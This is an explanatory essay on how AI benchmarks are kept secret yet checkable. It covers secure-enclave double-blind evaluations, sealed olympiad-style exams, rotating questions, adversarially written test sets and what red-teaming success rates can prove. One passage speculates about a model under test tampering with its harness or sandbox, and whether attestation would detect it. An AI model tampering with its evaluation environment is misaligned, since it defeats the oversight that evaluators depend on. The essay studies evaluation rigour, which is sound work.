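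If the developer's beliefs match what matters to society, the loss is zero. But if the developer correctly guesses that the pharmacists can test only two of the four skills, its weights are 50%, 50%, 0% and 0% instead of 25% each. The distance is 0.5 and the bound is $2B$, which is useless because the loss can never exceed $B$. The theorem guarantees something only when the distance is below 0.25.

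So secrecy works best when developers overestimate what the evaluator can test. The model also assumes that developers maximise their expected score, that they know about the important skills, and that the evaluator wants what is best for society. A developer that expects evaluators to test whatever is easiest to mark would still neglect skills that are harder to mark.

Developers also learn what is on the test over repeated rounds. If they start with accurate beliefs but update them as they see which tasks come up, the bound becomes

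$$\text{loss} \le 4B \cdot \frac{m}{m+N}$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks they have seen and $N$ is the number that exist. With 1,000 tasks in existence, this stops guaranteeing anything after 333. An evaluator that uses ten tasks per round would get through 33 rounds first. But if a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, each published average would have a standard error of about 6 points. Using 100 tasks per round would reduce the error to about 2 points, but the guarantee would run out in the fourth round. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to keep adding new kinds of tasks, because fresh questions of the same kinds don't stop developers from specialising.

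This argument conflicts with publishing a test's design. If the pharmacists list the drug classes they cover, as a public design would require, they also tell developers which classes are safe to ignore. Hiding individual questions prevents memorisation, but the incentive to train broadly comes from hiding the topics. There is also no evidence yet that real developers respond this way, since Truong and colleagues tested the theory only in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro.

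Advocates of full openness argue that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias, makes outside oversight harder and favours whoever has privileged access. FrontierMath supports the last point, because publishing it would at least have given OpenAI's competitors the same access. These advocates would deal with leakage by continually adding questions, which gets expensive when the questions are hard to write. One commenter on the contractor's post, citing Epoch's job advertisements, put the payment at $300 to $1,000 per problem. At that rate, replacing 300 problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000 before review, and the organisers might have to pay that again for each new generation of models.

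## Can a test be kept secret and its result still be checked?

The organisers of a hidden test have to trust the developer not to keep the questions it receives over an API, and everyone else has to trust the organisers' account of what they asked and how they marked it. Buying new questions for every round would reduce the organisers' reliance on the developer, but it would be very expensive and would not help anyone check the organisers' account. Some evaluators have instead tried to protect the questions with hardware. Others keep them secret only until the test is over, or replace them a few at a time.

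### Testing inside a secure enclave

An evaluator that ran the model itself could keep its questions from the developer, but developers of closed models guard their weights closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. They propose instead putting the model and the questions together in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment. The enclave's operator can't read its contents, and outsiders can remotely verify the software it runs. The evaluator doesn't see the weights, the developer doesn't see the questions, and both can stay secret indefinitely.

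Google DeepMind announced a pilot of this method in August 2026, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model about a year old. One evaluator, the non-profit auditor AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. PySyft, software made by the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the work between Google and the evaluators. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

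#### Encryption and remote verification

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but not while a computer is working on it. The processor running an enclave also encrypts the enclave's working memory. It makes a new key each time the enclave starts, keeps the key in dedicated hardware and destroys it when the enclave stops. An engineer at the cloud company who copied the memory or removed the disk would get only scrambled data.

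Before sending any prompts, the evaluator must use remote attestation to confirm that it is dealing with a real enclave running the agreed software. Otherwise, the machine might be an ordinary computer, or an enclave running a program that copies the prompts to Google. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the testing program, the system computes its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The chip signs a report containing these hashes, using a key that depends on secret numbers burned into the chip at the factory. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip.

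The evaluator also supplies a random number for the report to include, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Finally, the report contains a public key that the enclave has just generated, which the evaluator uses to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave. The evaluator sends the prompts only if every hash matches the expected value.

A matching hash is useful only if the evaluator knows what software it stands for. Trask and colleagues therefore want reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file and the same hash. The chip's firmware is closed, so the evaluator can't check it this way and has to trust the manufacturer for that part. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes attestation as evidence that a system was launched with the approved software. The strength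 of that evidence depends on the enclave's design, on an up-to-date list of approved hashes and on the manufacturer's signing system.

#### Approving code that the other side can't read

Chip makers designed enclaves to protect a customer from a cloud company. In a double-blind evaluation, two customers share the enclave and also need protection from each other. If they could both read all the code, they could approve it before sending in their data. But the developer's code for running the model may be a trade secret, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading method.

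Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code. Model code consists largely of ordinary operations from public software libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and the secret is which operations it uses and in what order. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the blacked-out parts call only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve code it can't fully read. The same rule prevents the evaluator's hidden code from sending the model's weights out of the enclave.

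If the pharmacists used this system, they could first write their testing script against a fake model with the same interface as the real one. Both sides would then upload their real code and data and review what the other had left visible. The enclave runs nothing until both approve. The two sides would also decide in advance who receives the results. The enclave's host can turn it off at any time but has no other special powers.

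#### What the pilot produced

Only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers to its prompts. Its staff graded them and gave Google a confidential report of qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Neither evaluation led to a published score, and Trask and colleagues don't report how many prompts the evaluators used or what the pilot cost. The pilot is decent evidence that two organisations can agree to test a real commercial model this way, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe the model is.

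The pilot did more to protect the evaluators from Google than to help others check the evaluators' work. An enclave that also did the grading could help them do so by signing the score together with hashes of the questions, the grading code and the weights. Readers could then confirm that the score came from that grading code, and that a later score used the same questions, without seeing any of them. This would work for the pharmacists' answer key, but not for answers that people have to grade by hand, as AVERI's staff did.

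The computing itself probably adds little delay. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from encryption at under 5%, although that figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the graphics chip, and was not measured in the pilot. Getting people to agree takes longer. In 2024, Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (as AISI was then called) tried an earlier version with OpenMined, using GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for their secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, including only 71 seconds to move the data and run the model. Real secrets bring in lawyers and security staff, and Trask and colleagues now name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

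#### What the evaluators still had to trust

The pilot fell short of the design in several ways. The engineers found it too hard to run Gemini using only operations from public libraries, so, with AVERI's knowledge and acceptance, some of Google's proprietary code ran in the enclave without being inspected or checked against the agreed list. Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code because each build uses private signing keys. The project also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, which gave Google a role in verifying software meant to keep Google out. The technical report's admissions of these problems are credible because half of its 30 authors are affiliated with Google.

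Normally, a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat an enclave. Here the cloud company was also the model's developer, and some of its uninspected code handled the prompts. There is no sign that any prompts leaked, and extracting them would have been much harder than reading an API log. Still, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) goes further than the technical report supports when it states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

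The evaluators also had to trust that Google had loaded the same model it offers to the public. Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but Google supplied the weights, and the published procedure does not compare them with the weights behind the public API. An evaluator could partly check this by sending the same harmless questions to both models and comparing the answers.

Larger models would be harder to test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. According to the 2024 report, the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model. Attackers have found similar weaknesses in earlier enclaves.

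An enclave also isn't suited to testing an agent that searches the web, because it keeps the questions secret partly by restricting outgoing data. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with cybersecurity tests, because if a model tampered with its harness or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This seems optimistic, because the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, and an agent that exploited a flaw in a running program might never change the hashed files.

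#### Secret questions can still be bad questions

An enclave can prove that the agreed program ran, but the program might mark correct answers wrong. Secrecy didn't prevent the errors in FrontierMath, and an enclave wouldn't have either.

The claim drawn from the score can also be too broad. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the test doesn't cover sustained conversations, that the AI system grading the answers makes errors, and that a good grade doesn't mean a chatbot is free of risk. A chatbot that refuses every dangerous request in its first reply might give in by the tenth. To find out whether the questions are good, someone who didn't write them has to read them or compare the scores with how chatbots behave in use.

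### Sealing a test until everyone has taken it

Organisers can let everyone read the questions after the test if they use them only once. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an occasional exam of this kind, modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. A small committee would keep the tasks secret from developers and the public until it had scored every model, then publish all of them with the grading code.

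The committee would first publicly call for difficult tasks. The simplest rule would bar task authors from entering a model in the same round. The committee would check the chosen tasks for ambiguity and loopholes, put them in an encrypted archive and publish the archive's hash. After the exam, anyone could compare the released archive with that hash to check that the organisers hadn't swapped a task after seeing the results. The hash wouldn't show whether a committee member had let a friend see the tasks before the exam.

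Developers would also have to submit their models before anyone outside the committee saw a task, which Cruz and Aji call a frozen submission. A developer couldn't adjust its model to the questions, or enter 27 variants and publicise only the one that scored highest, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena. The organisers would then run every model with the same harness and limits. In a sample set of rules, a model gets at most 30 seconds per question and 1,000 characters for its answer. Models with tools compete separately, with up to three tool calls per question. The organisers would also decide in advance when a failed run may be repeated, so they couldn't favour one developer over another.

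Many older contests already work partly this way. SemEval, a series of language-processing contests, releases test data only during the evaluation period. The TREC contests in text search have long used surprise topics and central judging. But in most such contests, entrants know the type of task months ahead and can build a system for it. Cruz and Aji would hide the types as well, so a developer wouldn't know whether the test involved solving logic puzzles or extracting facts from a document. This makes it harder to train toward the test, but the score also becomes less useful. A hospital that wants to know how well a model handles drug interactions learns little from an average over surprise tasks, unless some of them resemble its work.

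#### Whether a closed model stays frozen

Freezing an open-weight model is easy because the organisers can keep a copy and run it themselves. For closed models, Cruz and Aji would accept API access if the company commits to a particular version. The 30-second limit would make it hard for the company's staff to write the answers, but the company could still substitute a stronger model.

An enclave could make the promise checkable. The developer would load its weights before the tasks were unsealed, and the enclave would record a hash of the weights. If the weights changed during the exam, the hash would no longer match. The organisers could also publish the hash with the score, which would at least stop a developer from later claiming the score for a different model.

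#### Publishing afterwards

Publishing the tasks lets outsiders find mistakes that the committee missed. Cruz and Aji cite GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the maths test GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. Cruz and Aji use this to argue for a common harness, but the ranking changed because the questions were corrected, so it is a better argument for publishing the questions.

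In an Olympiad, these corrections could come after newspapers had reported the winner. Cruz and Aji say organisers who find a scoring bug during the exam should disclose it, fix it and rerun every submission. If outsiders find errors later, the organisers could re-mark saved answers.

D. Sculley and colleagues make a broader case for competitions in the 2025 position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They consider leakage the most important problem in evaluating generative AI, and argue that competition organisers have learned to prevent it because contestants keep trying to cheat. They work at Google's contest site Kaggle, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The Kaggle results from 2019 support them on one point, since scores on hidden data that contestants couldn't tune on were usually close to the public scores.

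Sculley and colleagues would rather have one clean measurement on new data than a test that anyone can rerun but that models may have seen. I think this is the right preference for ranking new models, but organisers don't have to give up reproducibility entirely. Once the tasks are public, anyone with a copy of a frozen open-weight model can repeat its run and should get roughly the same score. Scores for later models will be less trustworthy, because those models may have trained on the tasks.

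#### Making a new exam every six months

Expert-written tasks are expensive to use only once. ArxivRoll avoids that expense by automatically turning passages from papers recently posted on the site arXiv into new multiple-choice questions every six months. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, choose the sentences missing from a passage, or pick the text that comes next. After the evaluation, the organisers publish the questions and mark them as expired. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares ArxivRoll to a one-time pad, a code that uses each secret key for only one message.

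Liang and colleagues tested the automatic generator's stability by using it to make 32 versions of a test from the same computer-science papers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's scores varied by about 2.5 points, with a standard deviation below one point. This variation reflects chance differences in how the generator turned those papers into questions, and selecting different papers could add to it.

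It is less clear how well rearranging sentences measures a model's general ability. The three exercises' rankings agreed moderately well with Chatbot Arena's, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So the exercises measure something related to what Arena visitors like, but a model may rank differently on the two lists.

Liang and colleagues also use the new questions to estimate how inflated a model's scores on older public tests are. For a public test and a private test in the same subject, with scores $P$ and $Q$, their "rugged score" is based on

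$$2 \times \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

A model that scores 80% on the public test and 50% on the private one gets a value of about 0.46. Liang and colleagues read a high value as a sign of contamination or overfitting, but the private test might just be harder. A high value is stronger evidence of contamination or overfitting when other models get much lower values on the same two tests.

ArxivRoll's secrecy is also limited. Its source papers are public before the test, so a model trained recently enough may have read them, and a model with web search could find the original passages. The generator's code is also public, so a developer could run it on a million older papers and train a model on questions like the test's without seeing any live ones.

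### Replacing questions as they age

Some tests run continuously instead of twice a year, and their organisers add new questions as the old ones become less trustworthy. Cruz and Aji note that LiveBench draws questions from recent information sources on a rolling basis. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, takes problems from coding contests and records when each one first appeared, so an evaluator can limit scoring to problems published after a model's training data ended. These tests don't need to keep their questions secret, because they rely on each question being too new for the model to have trained on.

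Suppose the pharmacists add 40 questions a month, each about a drug interaction that doctors have just reported. A chatbot whose training data ended five months ago can be tested on the latest 200. If it gets 80% right, the standard error is 2.8 points, compared with 1.8 points for the same score on the original 500. To compare several chatbots fairly, the pharmacists can use only questions newer than every chatbot's training data, which leaves fewer.

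A date cut-off also works only if the dates are reliable. A developer may state when its pretraining data ended but add newer material in post-training. A question can be newer than its content, for instance if a contest reuses an old puzzle with the names changed. And a recent date gives no protection if the model can search the web during the test.

#### Comparing January's score with July's

Scores are hard to compare over time when the questions change. Suppose the pharmacists' best chatbot scores 80% in January and a newer one scores 81% on different questions in July. The newer one could be slightly better, but it could also be much better if the July questions were harder, or worse if they were easier.

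If the old chatbot is still available, the pharmacists can run it on July's questions. If its developer has withdrawn it, they can use anchor questions, which appear in both tests. For example, 100 of the 500 questions might be the same in January and July. In January, the old chatbot got 80% on the anchors and 80% on the other questions. In July, the new one got 85% on the anchors and 80% on the 400 new questions, for a total of 81%. The new chatbot did better on the anchors than the old one, and the new questions were harder for it than the anchors.

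Item response theory, the statistical approach behind exams such as the SAT, turns this into an estimate. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$, and assumes that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Rearranging the formula gives $\theta - b = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. A real analysis would estimate a difficulty for every question, but to keep the arithmetic short, we treat all the questions in each group as equally hard. The new chatbot's ability is 1.73 above the difficulty of the anchors and 1.39 above that of the new questions, so the new questions are harder by about 0.35. The old chatbot's ability was 1.39 above the anchors, which puts it 1.04 above the new questions. The formula predicts it would have got about 74% of them right and scored 75% on July's whole test. So the new chatbot leads by about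 six points, although the published scores differ by only one.

However, this estimate depends on the new chatbot getting just five more anchors right. If the new chatbot got ten anchors right that the old one missed, and the old one got five right that the new one missed, the standard error of the five-point gap is 3.8 points, so the two could still be equally good. With 400 anchors and answers in the same proportions, the standard error would be 1.9 points.

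Adding anchors also puts more old questions in the test, and old questions are the most likely to have leaked. If the new chatbot's developer logged the anchors in January and trained on them, the chatbot's July score on them would be inflated. The formula would then overestimate the difficulty of the new questions and exaggerate the chatbot's lead. Organisers can reduce this risk by keeping anchors out of the public part of the test and changing some of them each time, so that only neighbouring rounds share many questions. They can also look for anchors that have suddenly become easier for new models when similar questions have not.

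#### AILuminate's practice, official and reserve prompts

AILuminate combines several of these ideas. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes over 24,000 prompts per language, half for practice and half for the confidential official test. Developers can choose between four versions:

| Version | Prompts | Who can get the prompts | Grader | Publishable result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Anyone | Open-source | No |
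| Offline practice | 12,000 | Users under an MLCommons licence | Open-source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Users under an MLCommons licence | MLCommons' private grader | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Nobody outside the organisers' control | MLCommons' private grader | Yes |

A developer can practise as often as it likes, then take the official test when it is ready to publish a score. MLCommons says it designed the practice and official sets to be statistically equivalent, so the practice score should predict the official one well. Developers get nearly the same benefits as they would from an open test, but the published score comes from prompts they haven't practised on. Keeping the grader private also makes it harder to train a model to suit the grader's quirks.

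The developer can log the prompts used in each official test, so MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate in. AVERI's pilot used prompts from this reserve, and because they were run in an enclave, MLCommons should be able to use them again.

MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) proposes replacing prompts when measurements show that they have stopped working, instead of on a fixed date. For example, a prompt might no longer separate safer models from less safe ones, or almost every model might pass it. After each change, the system would check whether any of the 12 hazard categories had too few prompts, or too few at some level of difficulty, and commission new ones. MLCommons started building the system in 2026, so there are no results yet on how well it works.

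Dropping prompts that nearly every model passes will lower every model's pass rate, even if no model has become less safe. AILuminate has some protection against this because it grades systems by comparison with a set of reference models. If MLCommons runs those same models on each new set of prompts, they serve as anchors that stay fixed while the questions change. This works only while the reference models remain available, and a reference model that has trained on leaked prompts would make other systems look worse.

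The grader can change the scores too. MLCommons cites a 2026 analysis by Messing in which disagreement between AI graders over individual items accounted for 44% to 61% of the variance in safety measurements. A new version of the grader could therefore shift the results even if the prompts and models stayed the same. MLCommons plans to send the hardest cases to trained human reviewers. Organisers who change their grader could also have the new one re-mark some old answers to measure how much the change affects scores.

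Other parts of the plan weaken secrecy. MLCommons wants to let volunteers and vetted members of the public write prompts, in addition to the contractors who wrote the first version. This should produce more prompts and more varied ones, but more people will know some of the prompts. MLCommons also needs agreements with developers before it sends their models thousands of dangerous-looking requests, because the developers' abuse filters would otherwise block the requests. Through these agreements, developers learn which account the test is coming from.

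## What does human adversarial testing measure?

MLCommons chooses AILuminate's prompts before it tests a chatbot, whereas adversarial testers choose theirs as they go. Some organisers collect the inputs that fool one model and use them to test others, which may be unfair to the model that people set out to fool. Others want to find out how a single system fails, before or after its release. Each failure they find is useful, but the number of failures is harder to interpret.

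### Making a test from one model's mistakes

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowdworkers to write a test that would defeat the best models of the day. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each round had five steps:

1. A worker received a passage and one of the three answers, such as "definitely incorrect".
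2. The worker wrote a statement for which that was the right answer, then saw how much probability the model gave to each answer.
3. If the model was right, the worker wrote another statement, up to a limit of five in the first round and ten in later rounds.
4. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the worker's answer, and a third broke any tie.
5. At the end of the round, the researchers set aside some of the confirmed errors as a test, added the other examples to the training data and trained a stronger model to be the next target.

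One passage, for example, explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat," and the model judged this correct. The first two checkers disagreed with each other, and the third sided with the worker.

| Round | Target | Examples | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average tries per passage |
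|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 19,000 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa models | 47,000 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa models | 103,000 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The confirmed error rate rose slightly in the third round, probably because the researchers added passages from news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9%. In the last two rounds, about half of the apparent errors were not confirmed when checked, so without the check the reported error rate would have been about twice as high.

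BERT scored 0% on the first round's test because the test contained only examples it had already got wrong. In later rounds, the researchers picked a RoBERTa model at random from a group for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. RoBERTa scored 19% on the second round's test, below the 33% expected from guessing, although it scored about 91% on an ordinary test of the same task.

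Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench around this loop and extended it to three more tasks. By 2021, people had written about 36,000 examples for question answering, 20,000 for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 41,000 for detecting hate speech. The confirmed error rates were 34%, 35% and 44%, but they aren't comparable because each task had its own models and interface. Dynabench also reports a rate of 33% for inference, which is puzzling because nearly all of the 170,000 examples behind it seem to come from Adversarial NLI, where the overall rate was 9.5%. Perhaps the 33% describes only the newest round.

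This method is expensive because many attempts don't fool the model and people have to check the ones that do. Each Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary inference datasets. Kiela and colleagues hope the tests will stay useful for longer.

### Is the test fair to its target?

Suppose three chatbots each answer 800 of 1,000 drug questions correctly, and the pharmacists make a test from the 200 questions that chatbot A gets wrong. A scores 0%. Chatbot B, which the same company trained on similar data, shares 150 of A's mistakes and scores 25%. Chatbot C makes unrelated mistakes and scores about 80%. C ranks far above the others on the new test, although all three have the same score on the full set.

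Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that such tests reward models for being different from the target, whether or not they are better. A developer could even avoid the target's training data so that its model makes different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl also warn that these tests leave out skills the target has mastered, so nobody would notice if a new model lacked them.

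The Adversarial NLI results fit the first complaint. On ordinary inference tests, RoBERTa beat XLNet, a model with a different design, by about one point. After both models trained on all three rounds, XLNet led by 1.8 and 3.9 points on the two rounds that workers wrote to fool RoBERTa. RoBERTa led by 6.2 points on the round written to fool BERT. XLNet's leads are small relative to the standard error, which is roughly two points for such a gap on tests of about 1,000 examples.

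Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran a much larger test of the objection with 18 models, but they filtered existing questions instead of having people write new ones. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations, removed the questions these classifiers could easily answer, and tested all 18 models on the rest. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the one being ranked, nearly every model fell in the ranking, often by several places, and none rose. The rankings also changed a lot from one filter to another.

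Some of this reshuffling was probably noise. Most models scored 80% to 90% on one full inference test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, and guessing would give about 33%. With scores this close to guessing, a few lucky answers can change the order. Filtering with stronger models also left a larger share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of those may have been ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the comparison depended more on questions with less reliable answers.

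Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, provide better evidence about questions that people write. Their study involved 984 crowdworkers and cost about $50,000. They randomly assigned the question writers to fool BERT, to fool another model called ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions with no model to fool. Although they were mainly studying training data, they also published the scores of BERT and RoBERTa models that had not trained on any of the new questions:

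| Questions | BERT, exact answers | RoBERTa, exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 0% | 7.3% |

Questions that fooled BERT were very hard for RoBERTa too, so the workers had mostly found weaknesses that the two models shared. BERT still scored seven points lower than RoBERTa, though the two had tied on ordinary questions. This gap came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. When the sample also included failed attempts, the two models scored about the same. RoBERTa is closely related to BERT, so a less similar model might have outscored BERT by more.

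The study also supports the complaint about missing skills. Among the questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an ordinary sample of the same size. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at questions about dates, so workers who wanted a bonus stopped asking them.

### Does running more rounds help?

Defenders of the method reply that testing against a single model is only the first step. Once a model has trained on its old mistakes, workers have to find new ones, and over many rounds the questions should cover more of the task. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tried this for 20 rounds with ten passages and three groups of workers. One group had no model to fool, another faced the same model throughout, and the third faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round.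 Each group wrote 11,000 statements.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each group's statements and tested each one on about 1,000 new statements that experts had written without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. By the end, the model trained on the third group's statements made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. The third group's statements were also more varied in vocabulary and grammar.

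This is good evidence that many rounds produce useful training data, at least for ten passages, but it doesn't show that the questions make a fair test. Wallace and colleagues tested their own models on statements that nobody had written to fool a model, which is close to what Bowman and Dahl recommend.

Kiela and colleagues propose two other remedies. One is to use several kinds of model as targets, and the other is to test new models on every earlier round as well as on ordinary questions. Testing on the earlier rounds would show whether an old weakness had returned after the latest one was fixed.

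### The penalty in newer benchmarks

All of these studies used models much weaker than current chatbots. A 2026 study tested the fairness objection on newer benchmarks, whose builders filter questions with a panel of models. MMLU-Pro's builders, for example, removed questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly.

A panel member's vote matters only when exactly four of the other seven models get a question right. In that case, the question stays in the benchmark if the member fails it and is dropped if the member solves it. If the benchmark later scores the same answers the panel used, a model's own vote can lower its score but never raise it.

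Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, estimated the size of this penalty by assembling random panels from stored results. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, a model scored an average of 4.1 points lower when it was on an eight-model panel than when another model took its place. With a 96-model panel, the penalty was 0.4 points. On MMLU, the penalty fell from 6.5 points with eight models to 1.0 with 64.

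The penalty for being on the eight-model panel shrank when Li scored different answers from those used in the vote. It was only 1.2 points when the same models received the BigCodeBench tasks in another prompt format. When one family held four of the eight seats, its models outside the panel also scored 0.7 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

Li also looked at the original MMLU questions that were kept in MMLU-Pro. Five of the eight panel models scored 1.7 points lower on them than similar models outside the panel, after allowing for their scores on the full test. Llama-2-13b lost the most, at 5.4 points, while one panel model, Yi-6B, gained about a point. Four of the eight panel models were from the Llama 2 family. When Li included models descended from the panel, 36 pairs clearly changed order, and the model that fell behind was a Llama 2 descendant in all 36.

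Models from outside the panel's families that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions (guessing gives 25%) changed order no more than they would on a random subset of the questions. People also reviewed the questions after the models voted, so their choices may explain some of the changes. The penalty is therefore real but usually small, and it matters most for weak models and for families with many models on the panel.

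These results cover filtering, where the panel can only choose among existing questions. Someone writing new questions can search for one model's weaknesses, which could produce a larger penalty. The comparison of BERT with RoBERTa is more direct evidence on this, though it is much older.

### Probing a single system

A developer that red-teams its own chatbot to find out how it fails doesn't need the test to be fair to other models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of red-teaming as an "existence proof". It produces examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for, without needing to produce a number. Organisers often report an attack success rate anyway, and that rate depends heavily on how they ran the exercise.

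Testers differ in skill. In the study by Wallace and colleagues, one group faced an unchanged model for 20 rounds, but the group's success rate rose and fell because different workers took part. Someone who saw the rates for only two of those rounds might have concluded that the model had improved or got worse.

The number of errors found also depends on how much time testers have. In Adversarial NLI, workers took a median of 125 seconds to find a confirmed error in the first round and 189 seconds in the second. With a two-minute limit, they would probably have missed more than half of these errors.

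The testers' access, tools and background knowledge affect what they can find. The Adversarial NLI workers saw the model's probabilities, so they could tell when an unsuccessful attempt had come close. Testers who see only the final answer have less to guide them. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends matching the test to the person who might cause harm. An expert's success would be weak evidence of what a beginner could do, so if the concern is a beginner, the evaluator can use prompts from recorded conversations with beginners.

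Pay can influence which failures people report. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.75 for five questions and another $0.15 for each one that fooled the model, so a worker could double the base pay by fooling it all five times. This encourages people to find one reliable weakness and keep using it. A bonus for each new kind of failure would probably produce fewer questions that fool the model but a more useful list of failures.

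The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Chu and colleagues reported that, in a category covering political activities that OpenAI prohibits, more than 80% of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly allowed in two. A chatbot that answered all ten would therefore have scored as very unsafe with only one clear violation.

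Judges disagree even when the definitions are good. Wallace and colleagues kept a statement only if three out of three checkers, or four out of five, agreed on its label and no more than one person flagged it as unusable. This rule removed 37% of the statements from workers who faced the retrained model and 30% from workers who had no model to fool, so much of the disagreement was about ordinary language rather than trick questions.

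Expert red-teaming is also too expensive to repeat often. The AI Security Institute says red-teaming usually covers a narrower range of subjects than automated tests and tries each scenario only once. A system that behaves well on that attempt might not do so on the next. In an early plan, the institute would run automated tests first, within a few days, and save full expert red-teaming, which could take several weeks, for systems with worrying results.

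### What zero failures can prove

Suppose the pharmacists draw 300 questions at random from a large log of patients' questions, put them to a chatbot and get no dangerous answers. If the chatbot answers a random question dangerously with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in 300 independent tries is $(1-p)^{300}$. To find the 95% upper bound, the pharmacists look for the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

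$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

They can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tries gives approximately this upper limit.

A bound of 1% still allows up to 10,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tries. The calculation also assumes that the pharmacists recognise every dangerous answer. If they catch only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 1.2%. If the 300 questions are 30 questions with ten wordings each, and the wordings of each question tend to get the same result, the bound is closer to 10%.

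Now suppose the pharmacists write 300 questions themselves and again find no dangerous answers. The formula no longer applies, because these questions aren't a random sample of what patients ask. The chatbot might fail every question about herbal remedies, which make up 5% of the log. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly include some of those questions, but pharmacists who never thought of herbal remedies could write 3,000 questions without finding the problem.

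If skilled pharmacists search hard for a particular kind of failure and can't find it, that is evidence that the failure is difficult to trigger. But the strength of that evidence depends on a judgement about the pharmacists, and can't be calculated from the number 300.

Choosing the questions works better than sampling them at random when failures are rare. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 questions, a random sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including one. A pharmacist who suspects the right weakness might find such an answer in an afternoon.

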